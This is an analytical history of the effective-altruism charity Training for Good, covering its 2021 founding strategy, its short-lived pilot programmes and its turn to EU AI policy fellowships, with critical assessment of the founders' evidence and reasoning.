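# Jan-Willem van Putten and the founding strategy of Training for Good

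## The founding plan of 2021

Jan-Willem van Putten is a social entrepreneur who founded the charity Training for Good in 2021 with Cillian Crosson and Steve Thompson. They set out to train people for work on the world's most pressing problems. Their first plan was deliberately broad, and after a year they narrowed it to a few fellowships, mainly one that leads into European AI policy. The charity came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of doing the most good.

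The founders met at Charity Entrepreneurship, a London organisation that researches ideas for new charities, trains people to found them and gives them seed grants. Charity Entrepreneurship reported receiving over 2,000 applications for its two-month programme in 2021. Some of the 27 graduates started five charities, which shared $537,000 in grants. Training for Good received the largest grant, $175,000.

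In January 2021, before the team formed, Joey Savoie and Vaidehi Agarwalla recommended three ideas for "meta" charities, which are a step removed from direct impact, in their work for Charity Entrepreneurship. One was "EA training". They argued that the movement's most important talent gaps often change faster than people can learn the missing skill. A new organisation could survey the movement once or twice a year to find these gaps, then run a course of a few weeks two to four times a year, on a different subject each time. About half of the material would already exist.

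Van Putten had worked for over three years as a consultant at OC&C and EY Parthenon and had directed EA Netherlands, according to his WISE profile, *Jan-Willem van Putten*. He also helped run a ten-month "Impact Challenge" at the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in which civil servants devised their own improvements to the ministry's work. Halfway through it, Gotoh, van Putten, Iftekhar and colleagues (2021) reported in *Workshops to Improve Institutional Decision-Making in Government* that officials were very keen on good professional training and that writing tailor-made material took longer than expected. Crosson had been a primary school teacher and the training officer of a student mental health organisation in Dublin. Thompson, who joined half-time, had designed and led corporate training for over ten years.

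### Idle members and scarce skills

The founders of Training for Good published their plan on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, on 6 October 2021. They named two problems in the launch post.

One was unused talent. The movement had over 6,000 committed members, most of whom wanted careers that would do a lot of good, and many could not find one. Some of the most upvoted posts in the Forum's history describe that search. The founders thought the lack of anything concrete to do was driving people out of the movement. It also made recruitment less worthwhile, since the movement could not use the members it already had.

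The other problem was skill bottlenecks, shortages of people with particular skills, which hold back work that money alone cannot speed up. The founders relied on Ben Todd's estimates in *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), an article from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation within the movement. Todd put the money committed to effective altruism at about $46 billion and the number of active members at about 7,400, and thought the money had grown faster. He saw the greatest need for researchers who can think of new ways to spend large sums, entrepreneurs and managers who can run the resulting projects, and grantmakers who can judge them.

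Todd illustrated the gap with what he called "semi-made-up numbers". In his example, the movement has $50 billion and 7,500 members, and its donors employ 30% of those members at $100,000 each, which costs $225 million a year. If donors can spend 2% of their capital each year without running it down, they have $1 billion a year to spend and nobody to employ with the remaining $775 million. The same calculation for 2015, with $10 billion and 2,500 members, leaves $125 million.

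These figures were shaky. Of the $46 billion, $16.5 billion belonged to the team behind FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Todd had warned in the article that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value, and in a talk that October, 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, he said his estimates could be out by a factor of five either way. The founders also slightly misdescribed the total as money for movement-building and longtermist causes (those concerned with the far future), whereas Todd had counted donors to global health as well. The argument still holds without the FTX money, because removing $16.5 billion from Todd's illustration leaves $445 million a year unspent.

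Todd's article explains how the movement could be short of people while so many of its members had nothing to do. He estimated that about 240 supporting jobs a year came up in the problem areas his organisation recommended most, while perhaps 1,000 members early in their careers were looking for one. There were few such jobs because they had to be created by people able to lead projects, who were the scarcest of all.

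This is a problem for a training charity, because each capable junior it trains lengthens the queue unless it also produces leaders. But Todd wrote that leading roles typically require deep knowledge of effective altruism and a lot of trust within the community, and it is hard to see how a few weeks of teaching could provide much of either.

### Was training the remedy?

The founders conceded that training might not be the best answer to either problem and proposed to find out whether it was. They cited Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people into work for animals, which had compared its nine-week online course with one-to-one advice calls. It found weak evidence that the calls helped each participant slightly more, but that the course achieved slightly more per dollar. The founders also pointed out that 80% of the movement's members were under 35, and that over half put building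 up their careers ahead of having an immediate impact. Training can also serve any cause, so the charity could change direction if the movement's priorities changed.

Before recommending the idea, Charity Entrepreneurship interviewed about 40 experienced members of the movement, who were less sure. Training was "quite hit and miss in people's minds", according to its write-up, *What Areas Are the Most Promising to Start New EA Meta Charities*. Asked what new meta charities should concentrate on, 34% of the interviewees chose money, 26% ideas and 23% talent. The interviews came before the growth in funding that Todd described in July 2021, which may account for some of the difference.

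Michelle Hutchinson (2021) objected more directly to the January proposal in *Training Bottlenecks in EA*. She argued that good classes in general skills such as writing probably exist already, and that it would be surprising if effective altruists could quickly teach them better. She preferred mentorship, with regular feedback from somebody who is good at the work, though she noted that her own job as an adviser at 80,000 Hours might bias her towards it. Max Daniel replied in favour of training, drawing on his own experience. A student-run nonprofit in Germany had offered him many workshops, and although some were a waste of time, he had learned a lot there that he used every day. He found hardly any training at the two EA organisations he had worked for.

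Daniel's evidence suggests that the movement neglected training, and Hutchinson's doubt is about who should provide it, so both could be right. The founders partly addressed her doubt by promising to adapt existing courses where they could, bring in outside experts, and write new material only when necessary.

### Four pilots

Their method had three stages, which they called diagnose, design and deliver. They would identify the most pressing skill gaps through interviews, surveys and data, then build a programme for each gap. They would teach the programmes mostly online, using techniques from educational psychology such as spaced repetition and retrieval practice. A programme might teach a skill, teach a body of knowledge or help people plan their careers, and most would combine these.

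The founders wanted to test three theories of change, which are step-by-step accounts of how a programme should lead to its intended effect. They could train underused members of the movement for high-impact roles through the civil service and grantmaking courses. They could draw in experienced professionals to fill critical gaps through a week-long retreat. Or they could help people already in valuable positions achieve more there through a course in salary negotiation. They planned four pilots, small first runs held mainly to learn whether a programme works.

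| Pilot | Planned for | Trainees | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary Negotiation for Earning-to-Givers | November 2021 | People who take well-paid jobs in order to donate | They win raises and give more away |
| Effective Careers in the Civil Service | January 2022 | Students and recent graduates | They pick government careers by impact and get through the interviews |
| EA for Experienced Professionals | May 2022 | Executives with ten or more years of experience | They meet senior staff and fill management gaps in EA organisations |
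| Grantmaking for Impact | July 2022 | Aspiring grantmakers | They join funders inside or outside the movement, and more money reaches good projects |

Three of these ran in some form, and by late 2022 Training for Good had discontinued or handed over all three.

The list is a little strange given the founders' own diagnosis. The retreat and the grantmaking course addressed two of the three shortages Todd had named. The third was a shortage of researchers, and the founders listed a course for them as a possible future programme. The salary course was meant to raise money, the one resource the movement already had in plenty. Todd had concluded that the growth in funding lowered the value of earning to give, and had guessed that one more person well suited to a leading role was typically worth at least $3 million a year in donations. The founders expected their salary course to bring in $20,000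 to $22,000.

Charity Entrepreneurship's proposal started with a survey, but the founders announced the civil service course while their survey of policymakers was still open. That survey was meant to find out what trainable skill gaps policymakers had, "if any". The founders admitted that their understanding of the bottlenecks was "somewhat limited", and said they had picked these programmes largely because they expected to learn a lot from running them.

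### Why they started broad

The founders started broad because they did not yet know where to specialise, though they believed that an organisation should be narrow in order to excel. The first year was to be an "exploration year", in which they would value what they learned from a programme more than the good it did directly, and after which they would choose a focus. In the earlier interviews for Charity Entrepreneurship, many interviewees' views had seemed to fit the opposite approach of starting narrow, getting very good at something, and only then expanding.

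I think the disagreement comes down to how much a team can learn from a first attempt.

A short pilot quickly shows whether people sign up and enjoy it, but it takes several rounds to discover whether a format could be made excellent. With the equivalent of two and a half staff and four programmes to build in ten months, Training for Good would have little time for second rounds.

The founders also chose breadth because of what they called worldview diversification. They were uncertain which moral outlook and which picture of the world were right, and therefore how to rank causes such as helping animals, the global poor and future generations. They wanted to spread their effort across several causes, and added that returns probably diminish as more resources go into any one worldview. Uncertainty is a good reason for a movement to hedge, but diminishing returns are a weaker reason for a charity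 with $175,000, which was too small to exhaust the opportunities in any cause.

### How they scored the ideas

The founders began with a list of more than 40 possible programmes, drawn from Charity Entrepreneurship, Forum posts and their own brainstorming. They ranked these with a weighted factor model, a method close to the multi-criteria scoring that van Putten's group had taught at the ministry. They scored each idea on each criterion, multiplied each score by the criterion's weight, and added up the results. They then roughly estimated the expected impact of the ten best ideas and settled on four.

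Training for Good published seven criteria with weights that add up to 105%, not 100%. The table applies them to two programmes, a one-day salary course and a year-long course for future research leaders. The scores, out of ten, are invented for illustration and are not the founders' own.

| Criterion | Weight | Salary course (invented) | Research leaders (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainability: can the team teach this successfully? | 27% | 8 | 4 |
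| Ease of monitoring and evaluation: are the metrics clear? | 17% | 9 | 3 |
| Personal fit: does it suit the founders' experience? | 15% | 7 | 4 |
| Feedback loop: how soon will the result be known? | 14% | 9 | 2 |
| Theory of change: how credible is it? | 12% | 5 | 8 |
| Participants: how easy are they to find? | 12% | 7 | 6 |
| Neglectedness: how poorly do others cover this? | 8% | 4 | 9 |
| Weighted average, after dividing by 105% | | 7.4 | 4.6 |

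The salary course's weighted total is 27×8 + 17×9 + 15×7 + 14×9 + 12×5 + 12×7 + 8×4 = 776, which divided by the 105 weighting points gives an average of 7.4. The research course's total is 487, for an average of 4.6. With equal weights the averages would be 7.0 and 5.1, so the founders' weights widen the gap from 1.9 points to 2.8. Trainability, ease of evaluation and speed of feedback together account for 58 of the 105 weighting points, and neglectedness accounts for 8.

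The extra 5% does not affect the ranking if the weights are right relative to one another, because it raises every total by the same proportion. But if one of the weights is a misprint, two ideas with close scores could swap ranks.

More importantly, no criterion measures how much good a programme would do if it worked. The founders estimated this only for the top ten ideas, so they could drop an idea with enormous potential but slow, unclear results before estimating that potential. This makes some sense in an exploration year, because the team learns very little from a pilot whose results are hard to interpret. But it also means the team learns most about programmes whose results are easy to assess.

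### The test they set themselves

The founders gave themselves until September 2022 to produce "first signs of impact". They would compare their trainees with similar control groups and look for any of three results: more trainees entering high-impact careers, or at least reaching final interviews; significantly better career plans; and greater impact among people already in valuable roles. If none appeared, they would explore moving away from training or closing down.

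Few new charities publish a date by which they might shut, and the control groups were a serious commitment. Control groups help measure counterfactual impact, the difference a programme makes compared with what would have happened without it. This matters a great deal when the trainees are ambitious people who might have found good jobs anyway. But the standard for success was low, since any one of three signs would be enough and only the salary course had a numerical target. A better career plan is also close to what Savoie and Agarwalla had warned meta charities about in January, a "vanity metric" that looks like progress but does not track whether anyone acted differently. The schedule was also tight, because a grantmaking course in July would leave about two months for anyone to be hired.

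The founders expected to change course. They estimated about a 65% chance that they would decide not to run at least one of the four pilots.

### Questions from readers

The retreat for executives drew the most discussion under the launch post. A commenter named Jack asked whether there was any evidence that people over 30 would switch careers, and suggested high-achieving school pupils instead, who he thought would be more willing to change their plans. In one reply, the team conceded that it had little data. It had chosen experienced professionals because they had useful skills and the movement had mostly neglected them, so a trial would teach the team more. Programmes for gifted pupils already existed, and with pupils it would take years to see whether anything had worked.

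Van Putten also cited workshops he had helped organise at EA Netherlands for a somewhat older audience, with an average age of about 35. He said that three of the 25 participants had committed to considerable changes, pledging large sums and moving into high-impact roles. He called this a good sign, though he noted that there had been no control group. Asked how the 25 had been selected, he said that the marketing was aimed at Dutch speakers who wanted to do more good, and that most of them had heard of effective altruism but didn't really know what it was.

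That is encouraging but weak evidence. Three successes among 25 people are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 30%. The participants had come forward because they already wanted to do more good, and some might have changed their lives without a workshop. They were also, on average, younger than the executives the retreat was meant for. Another commenter added that several recent hires at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's core organisations, had been over 30 with no previous EA experience. This shows that such people can be hired, but not that a retreat would be a way to find them.

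A reader commenting on Charity Entrepreneurship's announcement of the new charities asked why there was no management training for staff at EA organisations. The answer was that the team was considering it for the second year, and might change the later part of the first year's schedule if it got new information. Another reader, commenting on the launch post, asked for the argument that grantmaking skill was a bottleneck. A pilot depended on that claim, but nobody replied.

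Another commenter urged the founders not to confuse "EA jobs" with "jobs at EA orgs", because those organisations could not absorb many people in the medium term. The commenter hoped for programmes that would equip many people for high-impact careers elsewhere. 80,000 Hours had published much the same view in July, when Todd wrote that the movement could have a massive impact through government policy without anyone taking a job "in EA". Of the four pilots, the civil service course fitted that advice best.

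## The first year of trials, 2021 to 2022

Training for Good ran six short programmes in nine months. By November 2022 the founders had dropped five of them and handed the sixth to two former trainees and a former intern. They thought a seventh programme, the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, was much more valuable, and gave up the other six mainly to concentrate on it. They found specific fault with only two, the courses in salary negotiation and grantmaking.

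Those two courses and a workshop on policy careers came from the launch plan. The founders added the other three programmes during the year: a contest for criticising the movement's ideas, a boot camp for entrepreneurs and coaching for leaders.

The fourth planned pilot, a week-long retreat for executives, probably never took place. Training for Good's November 2022 update does not include it in the list of first-year programmes, and the incubator's own list in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Training for Good* omits it too. The EA Forum's *Training for Good* page has no post announcing it either, but that is weak evidence because the page also has none for the boot camp, which did run. The founders had expected to drop at least one pilot, but losing this one left them without an answer to the question readers had pressed hardest, whether experienced professionals would switch careers.

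### Negotiating for Good

The salary course was for people who earn to give. About 25 people attended the first version in late 2021, according to Training for Good's *Apply to Negotiating for Good* (2022), and "quite a few" had soon negotiated sizeable raises. Another 35 took part in February 2022. In a three-hour online workshop, they built a case for a raise, planned the negotiation, including their counter-offers, and rehearsed the conversation with one another. A 90-minute practice session followed two weeks later. The course was free, but the organisers asked everyone to pledge at least half of any raise to effective charities.

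Training for Good reported that the participants' self-rated confidence in their negotiating skills rose from 2.3 to 3 out of 5. It also reported a "net promoter score" of 9.1 out of 10. This was probably the participants' average rating of how likely they were to recommend the course, since a true net promoter score is the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of detractors and runs from −100 to 100.

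At launch the founders had forecast $20,000 to $22,000 in extra donations. If everyone gave half of their raise, the 35 trainees would have needed raises of about $1,200 each to reach that total. Raises of that size are modest for people in well-paid jobs, and the course may well have met the forecast. But higher confidence is only a first step towards a raise or a donation, and the founders published no figures for either. Some trainees would also have won a raise without any help.

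The founders were unsure whether the course did more good than harm. A raise could persuade some trainees to stay in their jobs when they might have been better suited to working directly on an important problem. It could also discourage others from trying quantitative trading or starting a company, where they might have earned far more to give away. The better the course worked, the stronger this effect would be, because a larger raise makes a job harder to leave.

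The possible loss was large compared with the forecast gain of $22,000. Todd valued the work of a person well suited to a leading role at $3 million a year, so $22,000 was worth less than three days of that work. A 1% chance that the course kept one potential leader in the wrong job for a year would mean an expected loss of $30,000, more than the whole forecast. Todd's figure was a guess, and the founders did not report that any trainee had stayed in a job because of the course. But the worry follows directly from the article on which they had based their launch plan, and they could have considered it before the first workshop.

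### Impact Grantmaking

The grantmaking course was meant to help the movement spend its money well by training more people to choose what to fund. Training for Good's planning document, *Impact Grantmaking*, describes an eight-week course for up to about 20 people who already knew something about the field they wanted to fund. They would quickly investigate one problem area, survey who else worked on it, assess a possible solution, and then recommend how to spend $50,000 of real money. The grants would go to projects that large funders had missed, and would show employers that the trainees had good judgement. The founders hoped that within six months five to nine of the trainees would have grantmaking jobs, mostly at family foundations.

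The spring 2022 pilot was smaller, with about ten people taking part for six weeks and no money to grant. The founders judged it "largely unsuccessful" and suspected that the lack of grant money was the main reason, since most trainees could not see how to apply what they learned.

Leaving the $50,000 out of the pilot was a sensible precaution, because it was more than a quarter of the charity's seed grant. But the money was supposed to make the course more than a set of readings and exercises, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether the full version would have worked.

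There was some evidence that grantmaking skill was a bottleneck, a claim that a reader of the launch post had questioned. 80,000 Hours had estimated that the movement was giving away about $420 million a year, just over 1% of the money committed to it. At a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders, the median answer was that it should give 3%. The largest funder, Open Philanthropy, had held its grants roughly level for several years, partly to build up its staff. But a funder can also spend slowly because it is waiting for better information or for its investments to grow.

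Even if funders needed more grantmakers, a short course might not produce them. In early 2022, while designing the programme, Crosson spoke with about 20 grantmakers. They broadly agreed that an excellent grantmaker must first be an excellent generalist with a strong understanding of a particular field. Those qualities take years to acquire, and the course could at best add a last step. By November the founders called the results of their research and conversations "mixed" on whether the programme was needed. They never answered the reader more directly than that, and they had chosen the pilot before doing most of this research.

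The planning document also contains objections to the course. Employers might prefer a graduate to an untrained candidate who would have become a better grantmaker with the same practice. The course could teach bad habits, or teach everyone the same habits, so that funders all missed the same opportunities. It might also be worse than mentoring by experienced grantmakers. Michelle Hutchinson had made a similar argument about training in general.

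The founders' remaining reason for stopping the course was a new programme at FTX's charitable arm, which gave selected people a budget for grants. Crosson at first thought the course could complement it, but the founders later decided that FTX's programme probably did more than theirs could to diversify who made funding decisions. They published this explanation on 15 November 2022, four days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. They had dropped the course well before then, so the decision was reasonable when they made it, but one of their three reasons no longer held by the time they published.

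### The money behind the plan

FTX also mattered to the charity's premise that the movement's money had grown faster than its membership. FTX's founders accounted for 36% of the money in Todd's estimate, and their share was most of the evidence for this premise.

Todd's figures for 2021 come to about $6.2 million per active member, or $4.0 million without FTX. His illustrative figures for 2015 also come to $4.0 million, so without FTX, money and people had grown at about the same rate. This agrees with Todd's account, in which he thought the two had kept pace in 2020 and changed his mind after a July 2021 deal valued FTX at $18 billion.

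The surplus did not depend on FTX. Todd had already seen one in 2015, before FTX existed, at least for work on the far future and on building the movement.

Very little of FTX's wealth had reached charities by the time it vanished. Forbes estimated the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, at $24 billion in mid-2022, and Sempere (2022) put the total wealth behind effective altruism at close to $50 billion at its peak. The FTX Foundation had given out about $160 million, according to Forbes reporting cited by Sempere. The other main donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, were giving away roughly $700 million a year through Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, according to an estimate in Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022).

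The collapse therefore reduced expected giving more than current giving. That May the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, had imagined its donors eventually allocating $2 billion a year. Work to safeguard the far future lost the most, because Bankman-Fried had intended to concentrate his giving there. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had also fallen steeply that year, which reduced Moskovitz's fortune until they recovered.

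This gave Training for Good less reason to train people to give away billions and more reason to help donors earn, though it had already stopped those programmes.

### Impactful Policy Careers

The planned course for civil servants became a broader workshop for people considering any kind of policy career in Europe. It was meant to help them compare the options, judge which would suit them and make a plan. The founders ran it over two days in December 2021 and again over four weeks in March and April 2022. The first run included a question session with about ten people already working in policy, which *4 lessons from EAs working in European policy* describes. The founders later saw several participants move into policy jobs, or into ones with more impact, and these participants gave the workshop a substantial share of the credit. The founders did not say how many had moved or how large that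 share was.

Van Putten offered the workshop to Thijs Jacobs and Jana Wilke, who had attended the first run, and Moritz von Knebel, a former research intern, because Training for Good no longer had the capacity to run it. The charity cited no fault in the workshop itself. The new team announced a four-week run for November and December 2022 in *Back by popular demand*.

They published their results the following month in *What We've Learned from running an Impactful Policy Careers Workshop Series* (von Knebel, Jacobs and Wilke, 2023). About 70 of the 85 applicants took part, though an unusually high number dropped out. Only 27 answered the final survey. Of these, 14 said their short-term career plans had changed, and 16 said the same of their long-term plans or how they thought about them. The average number of job applications they were considering rose from 1.3 to 2.1.

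Fourteen is just over half of the 27, but only a fifth of everyone who started, and the people who stayed to the end were probably the keenest. The starting figure of 1.3 also came from the application forms, so if it covered everyone who applied, part of the rise could reflect who was left. Von Knebel and colleagues acknowledged the risk of bias, including their own interest in the workshop's success. They planned to check participants' LinkedIn profiles after about six months. A reader asked in November 2024 whether they had done so, and nobody replied.

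By January 2023 the three organisers were looking for successors, and the original workshop seems to have ended when they stopped running it. A programme with the same name exists today. In December 2024 the charity Animal Advocacy Careers announced the *Impactful Policy Careers Accelerator*, a week in Brussels for people who wanted EU jobs in food and farming policy. By 2026 Impactful Policy Careers was recruiting under its own name, for 20 places on a similar week about global health. It reported that over half of its 2025 participants had found relevant policy roles within six months. Neither announcement mentions Training for Good, so it is unclear whether the accelerator grew out of the workshop or only shares its name.

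### The unplanned programmes

The Red Team Challenge came closest to addressing the shortage of researchers, which the launch plan had left for later. A red team attacks an idea to find its weak points. In *Apply for Red Team Challenge* (2022), Crosson invited aspiring researchers to a short workshop. Teams of two to four would then spend four weeks criticising an influential claim in the movement. Each person would put in about 16 hours, and experienced researchers would judge the results. The challenge aimed to let people test whether research suited them and to counter groupthink.

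Thirty-five people took part, in ten teams, and some teams published their critiques. The founders reported nothing about the quality of the work or whether anyone went on to a research job. Crosson had expected to repeat the challenge between one and four times a year if it went well, but it ran only once. Just before the challenge ended, a larger contest for criticism of effective altruism opened. Its organisers meant it to complement the challenge, according to *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* (2022), but it may have made a second round less necessary.

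Capacity Ventures was for aspiring entrepreneurs, another group that Todd had called scarce. About ten people attended a three-day online boot camp, where they assessed their skills and planned how to improve them, partly through a project of their own lasting one to six months. All had reached the final stages of Charity Entrepreneurship's selection process, so some would probably have founded something anyway. Finalists who did not attend would have made a natural comparison group, but the founders published no results.

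The coaching was for leaders of EA organisations and people who might become leaders. The founders offered four one-hour sessions over three months with one of three coaches. They charged up to $175 a session, depending on what the client could afford. Twenty people had started by November 2022. The founders had promised to measure the coaching's impact but reported none. When they stopped offering it, they pointed to the growing number of other coaches in the movement.

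One of the three coaches, Tee Barnett, did publish results from his own separate trials, in which he gave 12 EA leaders free coaching over the winter of 2021–22. The coaching cost about $27,000 in total, or $2,250 per leader. He asked them what size of cash grant they would have valued equally. The average answer was $5,879, but the median was $2,000, so at least half of the leaders valued the coaching at less than it cost. Their median estimate was that it had increased what they accomplished by 5%. Barnett warned against taking the valuations literally. At least six of the leaders went on to paid or subsidised sessions, which is better evidence that they found the coaching useful.

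### What such small trials could reveal

The founders' November update contained no comparison with the promised control groups. Such a comparison might not have shown much anyway, because the largest first-year programmes had only 35 participants. If a fifth of applicants would find a suitable job without a course, and the course doubled that share, a trial would need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting even that large an effect at the usual significance level.

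Small trials are good at exposing practical problems. The founders learned from ten people that a grantmaking course without grants felt artificial, and they found out at little expense which programmes people would sign up for. They were also willing to act on weak results, which is hard after weeks of work on a project. But they could not learn from satisfaction scores which programme did the most good, and for four of the six, the only reasons they published for stopping were the wish to focus or the presence of other providers.

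The founders said they did not expect to prioritise writing up detailed lessons. They were a team of three with a new fellowship to run, and writing about abandoned projects would have taken time from the one that looked best. They did offer to share materials and to talk to anyone who wanted to continue a programme, and the new organisers of the policy workshop said the existing materials gave them "an enormous head start".

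Even so, they had justified the year by what they would learn, and most of what they learned stayed inside the team. Outsiders cannot tell whether the salary trainees donated more, or which of the grantmakers Crosson consulted doubted the need for training and why. A few pages would have been enough to report this. The three people who took over the policy workshop, working on it part-time, published their numbers, doubts and suggested changes within six weeks of the last regular session.

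## The turn to AI policy fellowships, 2022 to 2023

On 26 January 2022, van Putten and Crosson published four lessons about policy careers on behalf of Training for Good. They drew the lessons from a two-hour question session with about ten policy professionals, held during the first run of their policy workshop. The professionals were all members of the movement and ranged from a British civil servant to the founder of a think tank. Van Putten and Crosson asked readers not to change their minds much based on the session. Two months later, they announced the fellowship that would outlast Training for Good's other programmes.

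Some guests described a shortage of people who could write proposals that a legislature might pass, especially on animal welfare. Doing this well requires knowing how laws are made, judging what is politically possible, and framing an idea so that it appeals to the people deciding. Because people usually acquire these skills in a parliament, the civil service or a law degree, van Putten and Crosson suggested some graduates start there and join an advocacy organisation later.

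They also recommended party politics, which many people avoid because they will probably fail at it. Ministers' advisers have influence too, and somebody undecided between two parties might achieve more in the more conservative one, which has fewer reformers. They advised people to look at the whole range of policy jobs before choosing one.

The remaining lesson, about civil servants, mattered most for what the charity did next. Governments paid little attention to AI at the time, so a newcomer who knew something about it could quickly become the government's expert and have far more influence than a junior official normally would. Officials also change posts often, so one who stays in the same post can earn trust fairly quickly.

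This is plausible for early 2022, but such an opening lasts only while the subject is obscure. AI became widely known soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

### The fellowship as announced

Van Putten announced the EU Tech Policy Fellowship on 30 March 2022 in a post co-written with Crosson and Thompson. Training for Good offered EU citizens, mostly recent graduates and students about to graduate, a way into jobs regulating new technologies, especially AI. Fellows would join a six-week online study group in July and August, with about four hours of reading and an hour of discussion each week. They would then spend a week in Brussels for workshops, lectures and networking.

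After that, some fellows would work for about three months at a host organisation, such as the Centre for European Policy Studies or The Future Society, both think tanks. The others would get a month of interview training, mentoring and other help with applications to the European Commission (the EU's executive), political parties and similar employers. The charity expected to pay most fellows between €1,250 and €1,750 a month, for up to four months during a placement or one month of job-hunting. Applicants filled in a form, did a one- to two-hour test task and had an interview with Training for Good and the prospective host.

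Training for Good's draft syllabus, *Curriculum TFG Tech Policy Fellowship*, covered about 60 hours. AI governance took up 60% of the time, with subjects including discriminatory algorithms, the safety of artificial general intelligence, the military and the semiconductor market. EU policy-making and cybersecurity each got 20%, or about 12 hours. The EU section covered five subjects, including writing policy proposals, the skill that the guests in January had called scarce.

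A reader who knew many synthetic biologists asked whether the fellowship would suit them. The organisers replied that biological risks could count as risks from emerging technology, but that the first round of placements, and therefore the teaching, would focus on AI and cybersecurity. They said they would reconsider afterwards. In August 2023, European biosecurity was still only an idea for a future fellowship.

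The design followed the January lessons only loosely. The opening for newcomers was in government, whereas the placements were mostly in think tanks, where fellows can advise officials but have no official role. The job-application track was a better match. Van Putten and Crosson had also suggested that some future advocates should learn how government works before joining an outside organisation, but the placement track sent graduates to outside organisations first. However, a three-month placement is a good way to explore without committing to a career.

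### The first twelve fellows

The programme began in June 2022 with 12 fellows. By mid-November, six were in four-month placements at think tanks and four had received help applying to the Commission and other employers. The remaining two were using what they had learned for other purposes, such as a doctorate at Stanford.

In the same update, the founders wrote twice that they had placed seven fellows. The three groups already add up to 12, so perhaps one person had left a placement, or one of the figures is wrong. After the Brussels week, the fellows rated how likely they were to recommend the programme at an average of 4.9 out of 5.

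### The decision to narrow

In that update, on 15 November 2022, Training for Good announced that it would run only fellowships that put people directly into careers. The founders would focus on people in their first five years of work, including career changers, and find them entry-level jobs in careers that could do a lot of good but were unusually hard to enter. For the time being, those careers were policy and journalism.

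They argued that talented altruists neglect many valuable careers because no clear route leads into them. They also thought the movement should spread its members across different careers, like a portfolio, because returns in any one career diminish, nobody knows which career is best, and people have different strengths. They believed it had too few people in policy and journalism.

When a career is hard to enter because few people know how, a fellowship brings in people whom employers would otherwise never meet. But when it is hard to enter because many people want the jobs, a fellow may take a job from somebody almost as good. A reader later asked Talos Network, which now runs the fellowship, about this under its *Support Talos AI Policy Placements*. The reader wanted to know whether its fellows reduce the risks from AI more than the people whom employers would have hired instead.

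There was already at least one clear route into EU policy. The Commission takes on paid trainees twice a year for five months, and *EAs interested in EU policy* called this scheme one of the main ways into the field. But the traineeship is not specifically about AI, and AI policy does seem to have had a shortage of people. Civil society groups that the European AI Fund had supported after a 2020 call for proposals reported difficulty recruiting people with the right expertise. Their account is more reliable than the founders' because they had no stake in Training for Good's plans.

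The choice to train young people is less well supported. The founders were confident that the movement would keep supplying promising young people, but they did not explain why juniors would achieve more than experienced people. Todd had thought that leaders were the scarcest of all. Talos has since planned a 2026 programme for people with ten or more years of experience, after hosts suggested that a lack of such people was a major bottleneck. Talos says the idea is still untested. One problem with training juniors was the long queue for jobs at the movement's own organisations, which the fellowship avoided by sending most of them elsewhere.

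### Five reasons, tested

The founders gave five reasons for their new direction. One was that they had spread themselves too thin in the first year and now wanted to "do less and obsess". This is hard to dispute for a team of three, but it would have been an equally good reason to concentrate on the policy workshop. They had also narrowed the format more than the subject, since newsrooms and think tanks need different skills. They were still developing a third, unannounced programme, which was not one of the two they listed the following August.

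They also wanted to build on their most promising programme, citing its seven placements as evidence. But Training for Good had arranged those placements itself and offered the fellows stipends, so they were part of the programme and not yet a result of it. Placements were also an unfair way to compare it with a salary course, which could not have placed anybody, however well it worked. The hosts did interview the candidates, so the placements show that several think tanks wanted these people, at least when somebody else would pay for them.

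The founders were also attracted by the prospect of quick feedback. They expected clear signs of success or failure, such as offers of full-time jobs, within about six months of starting a programme. Their own timetable made this unlikely, because the 2023 fellowship would begin in late June and fellows on placements would still have about two months left after six months. In August 2023 Training for Good acknowledged that a successful career change can take 18 months or more, while Charity Entrepreneurship put the delay in Training for Good's main measure of impact at 12 months or more. By December 2023, 18 months after the first fellows started, the second cohort was well into its placements and applications for the third had closed.

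The founders believed they had a comparative advantage because running a fellowship required skill in spotting openings, building partnerships and choosing candidates, not expertise in the career itself. They had shown that they could find partners, but somebody who does not know AI policy will struggle to tell which candidates would be good at it. The hosts helped with this by taking part in the interviews. By August 2023, however, the founders were looking for an AI specialist, ideally with three or more years in AI governance, to design the training and later take over one of the fellowships.

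The last reason was that placing people directly removes steps from the theory of change. A workshop has to change somebody's plans, and that person must then apply for jobs and get one. The probabilities below are invented, only to illustrate the argument.

| Step | Planning workshop (invented) | Placement fellowship (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Decides to enter policy | 50% | already decided |
| Applies for suitable jobs | 50% | not needed |
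| Gets a first position | 20% | 90% |
| Moves from the placement to a job | not needed | 50% |
| Ends up in a policy job | 5% | 45% |

The workshop's overall chance of success is 50% × 50% × 20% = 5%, and the fellowship's is 90% × 50% = 45%. The fellowship adds a step after the placement ends, but it avoids two steps where people often drop out and makes a first position much more likely.

The ninefold advantage does not account for what participants would have done anyway. Fellows had to pass a test and an interview, so many were probably strong candidates already. Suppose 30% of fellows would have found a policy job without help, compared with 2% of the workshop's participants. The fellowship would then raise a participant's chance of a policy job by 15 percentage points, and the workshop by 3. Seven placements would produce about one extra policy career, while a workshop for 70 people,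 the size of the one von Knebel's team ran that autumn, would produce about two at a much lower cost.

With other guesses, the fellowship would come out ahead. The argument about steps holds for each participant, but it cannot show which programme does more good for the money.

The step from placement to job matters most. In a student fellowship run by the European Journalism Centre, 35% of the 2021 fellows found work at their host newsroom or through its network. Others may have found jobs by different routes, but if only 35% of policy placements led to jobs, a fellow's chance of a policy job would fall from 45% to about 32%, barely above the 30% assumed without the fellowship.

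Placements are easier to measure. Von Knebel and colleagues had to rely on what participants said about their plans, and fewer than half answered. An organiser with a dozen fellows can find out where each of them works.

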